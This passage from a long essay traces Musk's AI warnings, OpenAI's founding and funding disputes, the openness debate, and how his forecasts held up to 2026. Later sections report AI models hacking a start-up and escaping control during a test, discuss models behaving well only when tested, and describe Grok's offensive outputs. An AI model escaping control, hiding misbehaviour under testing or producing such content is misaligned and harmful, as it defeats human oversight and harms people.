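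It also noted that deep learning ended up somewhat under-represented. FLI had advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds, perhaps for that reason. The gap looks unfortunate now, since the systems that became powerful over the following decade came out of deep learning. The grants certainly paid for research time and drew academics into a new field, but it is much harder to establish whether they made any AI system safer.

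### Altman's Manhattan Project

On the evening of May 25, 2015, while FLI was still choosing its winners, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator (YC), emailed Musk. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had decided "almost definitely not." In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested that YC start "a Manhattan Project for AI," with a non-profit holding the technology for the world and the researchers earning what they might at a successful start-up. Musk answered two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation." The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

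*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the fuller plan that Altman sent Musk on June 24. The laboratory would try to build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement." Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building. A five-person board, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever that was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

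That was a week before FLI announced its grants, and most of the funded projects would not start until about September. Musk agreed to build AI before the safety research had begun, so disappointment with that research was not his reason.

Musk also agreed to delay a public letter about regulation. Altman wanted to wait until the laboratory was under way, because he thought more people would support the letter then, and he offered to leave Musk's name off it. Eight months earlier, at MIT, Musk had said he was leaning toward regulatory oversight.

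By October they were discussing money. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* summarizes an email in which Altman suggested that Musk commit an initial $100 million. Altman also proposed a "Safety Board" as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund a laboratory that later went in the wrong direction.

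But he had not settled on a structure. On November 20 he told Altman that it was probably better to have an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit." In another email that month, apparently written a couple of days later, he wanted an independent charity devoted to "strong AI distributed widely to humanity." He also explained his motive most clearly there, writing that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat," "then action should follow belief." He accepted that the project might take time away from SpaceX and Tesla, and that his open involvement would shock many people.

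Musk's first idea for a name was "Freemind," meant as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach." He also liked "Freeman," after the scientist hero of the video game *Half-Life*. In Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), he says it sounded like what they were trying to achieve, "maximum freedom of action for humanity."

OpenAI announced its founding on December 11. The other leading founders were Greg Brockman, who became its president, and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher from Google. Three days before the announcement, Musk had drafted its opening paragraphs and told Altman that its whole point was to attract top talent. His draft promised to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity and to keep its power from becoming too concentrated. It did not mention existential risk or any danger from the machines themselves. Musk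 may have left these out of tact, since he was trying to recruit researchers whose field he had compared to summoning a demon.

### One billion dollars

Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. On November 22 Musk told Brockman that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and that they should announce $1 billion. "This is real," he added. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

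In December the founders announced that donors had committed $1 billion, but said they expected to spend only a small part of it in the next few years. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) says the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk claimed in 2023 to have given $100 million. Under questioning in court in April 2026, he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He argued that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would not exist without him.

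OpenAI's side and Musk's testimony give different figures for Musk's donations, but even the larger is less than 5% of the $1 billion. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) puts its total charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million. If Musk had covered whatever nobody else provided, he would have owed about $870 million more. But his email set no deadline, and by 2017 he was losing trust in his co-founders. That August, during negotiations over who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI, his money manager held back the usual quarterly $5 million, and Musk told him to keep holding it. Musk left the board in 2018, and the jury in his lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit found that he had sued too late, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

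OpenAI's lawyers argue that, strictly speaking, Musk gave it no cash, because the money passed through YC and through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that take legal ownership of a gift before passing it on. The money still came from Musk, but the route it took matters for his right to sue.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gave the jury a simpler explanation for all this: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" The word, more often spelled "speciesist," here means someone who favors humans over future digital life. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk said the insult came at a 2015 meeting where Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and, in Musk's view, did not take the risks seriously.

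Other accounts date the quarrel differently. Isaacson places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, and Musk's 2024 complaint also describes the two men arguing that year, but the New York Times reporters place it at his birthday party in July 2015. They may have argued more than once. The insult can't have prompted OpenAI's founding if it came in July 2015, because Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan in June. A 2013 date fits better with Musk's attempt to keep DeepMind away from Google.

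In the emails, Musk also seems more concerned about Hassabis than about Page. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." According to AIChief, Brockman testified that the first thing he recalled Musk asking at an early dinner about AI was whether Hassabis was evil. When a New York Times assistant asked Musk in April 2016 about Zuckerberg's criticism, he replied that people should distribute AI's power widely so that no one company or person controlled it, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

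Page's remark probably deepened Musk's distrust of Google, but OpenAI began as Altman's proposal. Musk also had a reason to present himself to the jury as defending humanity, since his case depended on OpenAI's charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk's safety concerns grew stronger whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk's bid for DeepMind fits that suspicion, but his donation to FLI doesn't, because it funded research by people who did not work for him.

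The quarrel with Page shows how Musk's worry had widened. If Page really did not mind machines replacing people, solving the control problem would not be enough, because a machine might carry out the wishes of someone who didn't care whether humanity survived. Musk's answer was to prevent any single owner from controlling such machines.

### Should AI be open?

OpenAI planned to spread AI so widely that nobody could use it to dominate everyone else. Musk's draft announcement described AI as "an extension of all individual human wills." In March 2016, with Musk's approval, Brockman explained to a Wired fact-checker that if many AI agents were roughly equal in ability, the rest could restrain any one that turned out to be harmful. He added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers and that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

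Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, attacked the plan in "Should AI Be Open?" on December 17, 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. He thought its founders were worrying too much about who would use a superintelligence when nobody yet knew how to control one. Until that problem was solved, he argued, sharing the technology would only increase the number of people who could make a fatal mistake. He also argued that openness would help careless groups more than careful ones, because a group that skipped the safety work could use everyone else's results and finish first.

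Hassabis sent the essay to Musk on January 2, 2016, and told him that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the risk. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders within minutes. Lawyers redacted Hassabis's name when they first released the email, but it appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

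Sutskever summarized the essay's argument fairly. If AI improves very suddenly, which he called a "hard takeoff," and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He did not dispute this, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science." He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes." Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

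Sutskever's reply addressed the danger of giving an unsafe design to a reckless stranger, but it gave up the original strategy of having many agents with similar capabilities restrain one another. If OpenAI stops sharing its science when the science becomes powerful, one laboratory will hold the most dangerous knowledge, and the public will have to trust the people who run it. Sutskever and Brockman raised a version of this problem with Musk in September 2017. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship," so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose.

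The strategy of balance is more likely to work if AI improves gradually, because many groups could then keep pace and an early accident might affect only one of them. But openness might not weaken the leader. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI for Tesla, warned that publishing might make things worse if a lab couldn't afford to compete with Google, since Google could easily copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

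OpenAI later cited Musk's "Yup" against him as proof that he had never expected it to open-source AGI. The reply is good evidence of that, though the public and the donors could learn little from one word in a private email. OpenAI's legal commitment to open source was also weak. Its original certificate of incorporation committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable," and in 2020 OpenAI replaced "open source" with "distribute."

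### Another man with a pentagram

Little more than a year after telling an MIT audience about the man who is sure he can control the demon, Musk helped found a laboratory that intended to build AGI. The best defense of this is in Altman's first email, which is that if someone is going to build AGI anyway, it's better for people who are afraid of it to do so.

But DeepMind's founders had already used much the same argument about themselves, and Musk had not found it reassuring. The argument also holds only if a new laboratory doesn't make the others hurry, and OpenAI was competing to advance AI faster, whatever its motive. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind planned "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits, and he asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Musk told the staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin." By February he wanted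 a significant result within six to nine months, to show that OpenAI was serious.

Musk's spending did not come close to matching his advice either. In March 2015 he said that people should put vastly more effort into AI safety than into advancing AI, but he then gave OpenAI nearly four times as much as he had pledged to FLI. The comparison is rough because some of OpenAI's work was on safety.

Musk seems to have been aware of the risk. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for an early supercomputer for OpenAI, whose goal he described as developing safe AGI "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions." Unlike the man in the demon stories, Musk was not sure of himself. Even so, the most specific safeguard he and Altman had discussed was requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released anything dangerous. That could stop people from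 giving the technology to the wrong user, but it would not protect against a machine that was already dangerous inside the laboratory, which is what Bostrom had warned about.

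## How the warning has held up, 2016 to 2026

By 2016 Musk worried more about who would set an AI's goals than about an AI forming its own. In Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold*, released that August, he says the biggest risk is not an AI with "a will of its own" but one that will "follow the will of people that establish its utility function." His example, in a clip that Fortune published, is a hedge fund that tells its AI only to maximize the value of its portfolio. The AI could decide that the best way is to bet against consumer stocks, buy defense stocks and start a war.

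Nobody at the fund wants a war, so this example is still close to the spam filter that decides to get rid of humans. In his emails that year, Musk described a different danger, a world ruled by DeepMind. A machine can rule on its owners' behalf only if they can control it, so this scenario assumes that the wrong people have solved the control problem.

The two dangers call for nearly opposite policies. Every new laboratory trying to build a superintelligence adds to the risk if nobody can control one, while a rival laboratory offers protection if the danger is that a single owner will control it. Musk believed in both dangers, but founding OpenAI made sense mainly as a response to the second.

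### The fight over OpenAI

In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that donations would never pay for AGI and began negotiating over a for-profit company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which the company published while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, says he demanded majority ownership and full control because not having it had hurt him in the past. When the founders discussed succession, he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. The talks collapsed that September, the same month Sutskever and Brockman warned him about an "AGI dictatorship." Musk had said in an email that he would have control only at first and that a growing board would soon dilute it.

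He then tried to persuade them to merge OpenAI into Tesla. At the end of January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google," and in February he left.

This is one side's account, but some of what OpenAI published supports Musk. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that "the true answer is that we want him out." He also wrote that taking the non-profit from Musk and turning it into a company without him would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt." Musk had grounds for distrust, but he had helped found a laboratory to stop any one person from controlling AGI, and within two years he was asking for that control himself, at least at the start.

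In May 2026, a jury sided with OpenAI against Musk because he had missed the deadline for filing his claims. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, as Musk alleged.

### Five years, or ten at most

Musk's forecast with the clearest deadline is a comment that appeared briefly on Edge.org in November 2014. It put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most, that is, by November 2019 or November 2024.

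If he meant a catastrophe, he was wrong on both dates.

He may have meant that general AI would do serious harm. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, well inside the first limit, but driving software is narrow AI, which Musk had expressly excluded. By the second limit, chatbots could discuss almost anything. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. If her claim is right, that is a grave harm. But those chatbots could not do most intellectual tasks as well as people, and Musk had been writing about superintelligences escaping onto the internet. He was wrong on this reading too, though less clearly.

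The forecast holds up best if Musk meant only that the danger would become real by then. In 2019 there was little sign of it. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. In 2023 Hassabis, Altman and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." People with the "direct exposure" Musk had claimed for himself had come to agree with him within his ten-year limit, though their signatures don't prove that the risk was real.

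Musk's wording slightly favors this last reading, since he placed the *risk* in the five-year timeframe. But "10 years at most" sounds like a deadline for an event, and his forecast deserves only a little credit because it succeeds only on its loosest reading.

### What a 10% forecast can show

In a February 2016 email in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk wrote that the chance of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He said it might not pass 50% in two to three years, "but it likely moves past 10%." Sutskever replied that morning that AI still lacked key ideas. He said machines could not yet learn well without labeled examples, apply what they had learned from one task to another, or keep learning over a lifetime, and that they were "doing pretty badly with language."

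Three years later DeepMind had beaten the world's best Go players but had not built a general AI. Musk could still have been right, because something with a 10% chance of happening usually doesn't happen. If a skeptic had put the chance at 1%, the actual outcome would have had a probability of 99% on the skeptic's estimate and 90% on Musk's. Someone who had found the two estimates equally credible beforehand should afterwards favor the skeptic's by only about 52% to 48%. Even if ten independent events each had a 10% chance of happening, the chance that none of them happened would be about one in three.

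Musk also gave a reason to discount his figure when he wrote in the same email that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors." A number chosen on that principle includes a safety margin, so it is not a best estimate.

Musk's 2018 verdict that OpenAI faced "certain failure" is different, because a single success can refute it. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google rushed to catch up. Musk could reply that OpenAI had changed course by taking billions of dollars from investors, and OpenAI says he gave it no chance without that much money. But he hadn't believed it could raise such sums. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk said that donors who saw the $10 billion target would "run to the hills."

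### The experts and the critics

Vincent Müller and Bostrom conducted the survey of AI researchers that MIRI cited in 2014. They defined human-level AI as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. No such machine existed in 2024, but the most-cited scientists had given it only a 10% chance of existing by then, so its absence hardly counts against them, just as DeepMind's failure hardly counts against Musk. Respondents as a whole also put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three. Some of them had been recruited through conferences on AGI and were probably more worried than most of the field. Still, Musk stood out in 2014 mainly for how soon he expected trouble.

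Musk's critics were right that general AI would not cause catastrophe or serious harm by 2024. By that standard, the LessWrong commenter who said that the remaining obstacles were not "5-10 year hurdles" was correct. The critics did worse on whether the danger would become worth worrying about. Brooks had called it a mistake to worry "anytime in the next few hundred years." Most of that time is still to come, so nobody can refute him yet, but his reasoning has held up poorly. He thought that progress in deep learning was not progress toward general intelligence, but deep learning has produced chatbots that can write software, explain a contract and translate a poem.

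Ng's criticism has held up better than Brooks's. Ng said in 2015 that he saw no productive way to work on the problem *yet*. Much of companies' safety work now consists of testing finished models for deception and disobedience, which nobody could have done before the models existed.

Musk's level of alarm is no longer unusual in the AI industry. A safety researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reports similar warnings from others. These are opinions, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of the industry.

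### Can the makers control it?

Musk claimed at MIT that the people building AI were too sure they could control it. In 2026 there was finally some evidence to judge that claim by.

In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). Companies presumably watch their models closely during such tests, so this loss of control is a reason to doubt the builders' confidence.

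Some evidence counts against the warning. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and no AI has yet caused anything like the disaster Musk feared. OpenAI's models misbehaved where people could see it, whereas Bostrom had feared that a dangerous machine would have a spotless record.

That is less comforting than it sounds, because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and a model that can tell might behave well only during tests. Bostrom's treacherous turn requires this ability, but the ability isn't evidence of one, because a well-behaved model could notice a test just as easily.

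None of these systems is a superintelligence, so nobody has tested the strongest version of Musk's claim. The weaker version, that the people building AI would not be able to control it reliably, has held up better than the dates he predicted. His view of those people as sure of themselves has held up less well, because people inside the industry now warn that AI could kill everyone.

### Calling for a pause and starting a company

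In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed it. About two weeks earlier he had incorporated xAI, which he announced in July as a competitor to OpenAI and Google.

The core of the charge of inconsistency is that a pause would have held back everyone ahead of Musk while he hired staff and bought chips. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk deals with existential risk in ways that let him "justify his actions" and sleep at night.

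Musk defended himself to Isaacson on the podcast The Builders in October 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he said that the threat remains and he has never denied it, but that no individual can stop a worldwide race. He said he could watch from outside or take part, and that taking part gave him some means of correcting the technology's course.

Altman had made much the same argument in his first email about OpenAI. In July 2026 Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then spun out of it, and that the result had "accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention" (transcript in *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He concluded that one could be sad about it "or join the club." By his own account, his attempt to make AI safer by joining the race had sped it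 up. One more entrant probably adds less speed to a crowded race than OpenAI did in 2015, but it also has less of the influence on which the defense of joining depends.

So it matters whether xAI is any safer than its rivals. Musk plans to build an AI that seeks the truth and is curious about the universe. He told Isaacson that such an AI would value human civilization because a living, expanding society is far more interesting than a dead universe. He also thinks nobody should force an AI to lie. His example is HAL 9000, which killed its crew and delivered the bodies to satisfy orders both to take them to their destination and to hide the purpose of the trip from them.

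Avoiding contradictory orders seems sensible. Curiosity is a weaker safeguard, because an AI could find people interesting without caring about their welfare, just as biologists are curious about mice but still experiment on them. In Bostrom's terms, curiosity is another final goal, and an AI that pursued it single-mindedly might keep people for study, or need only a few of them.

xAI's record so far does not suggest a safer laboratory. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI blamed instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. It was a small case of the "bad utility function" that Musk had warned about, with his own company as the author. Around the new year of 2026 users got Grok to make sexualized images of real women and of children, which led to investigations in several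 countries. FLI, which Musk had funded in 2015, gave xAI a D in its July 2025 safety index, while the best company, Anthropic, got a C+. The Grok scandals have little to do with extinction, but a company that can't keep its chatbot from praising Hitler is poorly placed to claim that it will guide a superintelligence.

### From regulators to rivals

Musk supported regulation for longer than his critics tend to acknowledge. In 2017 he urged US state governors to regulate AI before something went wrong. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Because it would have applied to Musk's own company, xAI, his support for it is better evidence of his sincerity than the pause letter.

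By October 2026 Musk had lost faith in legislation. He told Isaacson that a law takes years to write while models change in weeks. He would prefer each leading company to give its main competitors full access to a new model a week before release. If a rival found that the model could help someone build a nuclear bomb, its maker would have to delay the release and fix the model.

Competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults. But Musk didn't explain who would enforce a delay, and a check before release wouldn't protect against a model that is already dangerous inside the laboratory. The scheme also depends on trust. Musk told The Economist in July that he could set aside personal differences for the good of the world, but when Isaacson asked in October whether OpenAI could take part, he said that would be difficult because it had used up its credibility. Anthropic passed when he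 met its core team, before providing it with computing power, to see whether anyone would set off what he called his evil detector.

### "Let's enjoy the ride"

In October 2024, while raising billions of dollars for xAI, Musk said that AI was "most likely going to be great" but that there was a chance, perhaps 10% to 20%, that "it goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). His recent figures are similar. In September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him 10% to 20%, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Later that month, Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026), a Russian tabloid report of an interview with China Media Group, gave his estimate as about 90% for a good outcome and 10% for a bad one. Neither 2026 report is a strong source, and "goes bad" need not mean extinction.

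In his recorded remarks, Musk has become vaguer about the risk. When Minton Beddoes asked whether he still believed his 10% to 20% estimate, he said only that the risk was "not zero," and then talked about the heat death of the universe. She asked whether he would board one of his rockets if it had that chance of blowing up. "Yes," he said, "but you can't do anything about it."

On December 1, 2026, in an interview with the magazine Tablet, Musk again said the chance of a superintelligence getting out of control and destroying all or nearly all of humanity was not zero, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026). In the same answer, which was about how far civilization had come, he mentioned natural disasters and world war before AI. In 2014 he had guessed that AI was the biggest threat.

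Musk expects AI to surpass humans soon, but he has pushed back the date. In March 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human by 2025 and to exceed the sum of human intelligence in 2029, five years later. In July 2026 he guessed that the second milestone was still "roughly five years" away, which means about 2031. His 2025 forecast was too early, since the best models at the end of that year still couldn't do many things that competent professionals do every day.

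He also told The Economist that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years' time, any more than chimpanzees are in charge of people. Speaking to Isaacson, he compared humanity's future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom people mostly leave alone. But permanent life in a reserve would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. In 2026 he expects the loss of control that he warned would be a disaster in 2014, but he thinks the most likely result is "incredible abundance for all."

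Musk told The Economist that he couldn't stop AI, and that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it." Those remarks are hard to reconcile with the letter he signed in 2023. They also fit badly with the report in *Three AI's Reveal Why AI Could End Humanity and Whose to Blame* (Shalev, 2026) that in September 2026 he agreed within hours when Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. If the report is right, Musk either changed his mind in two months or thinks AI can be slowed but not stopped.

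In August 2014 Musk hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of his Tablet interview, he now says that humanity may be just that, but that he is still on the human team.
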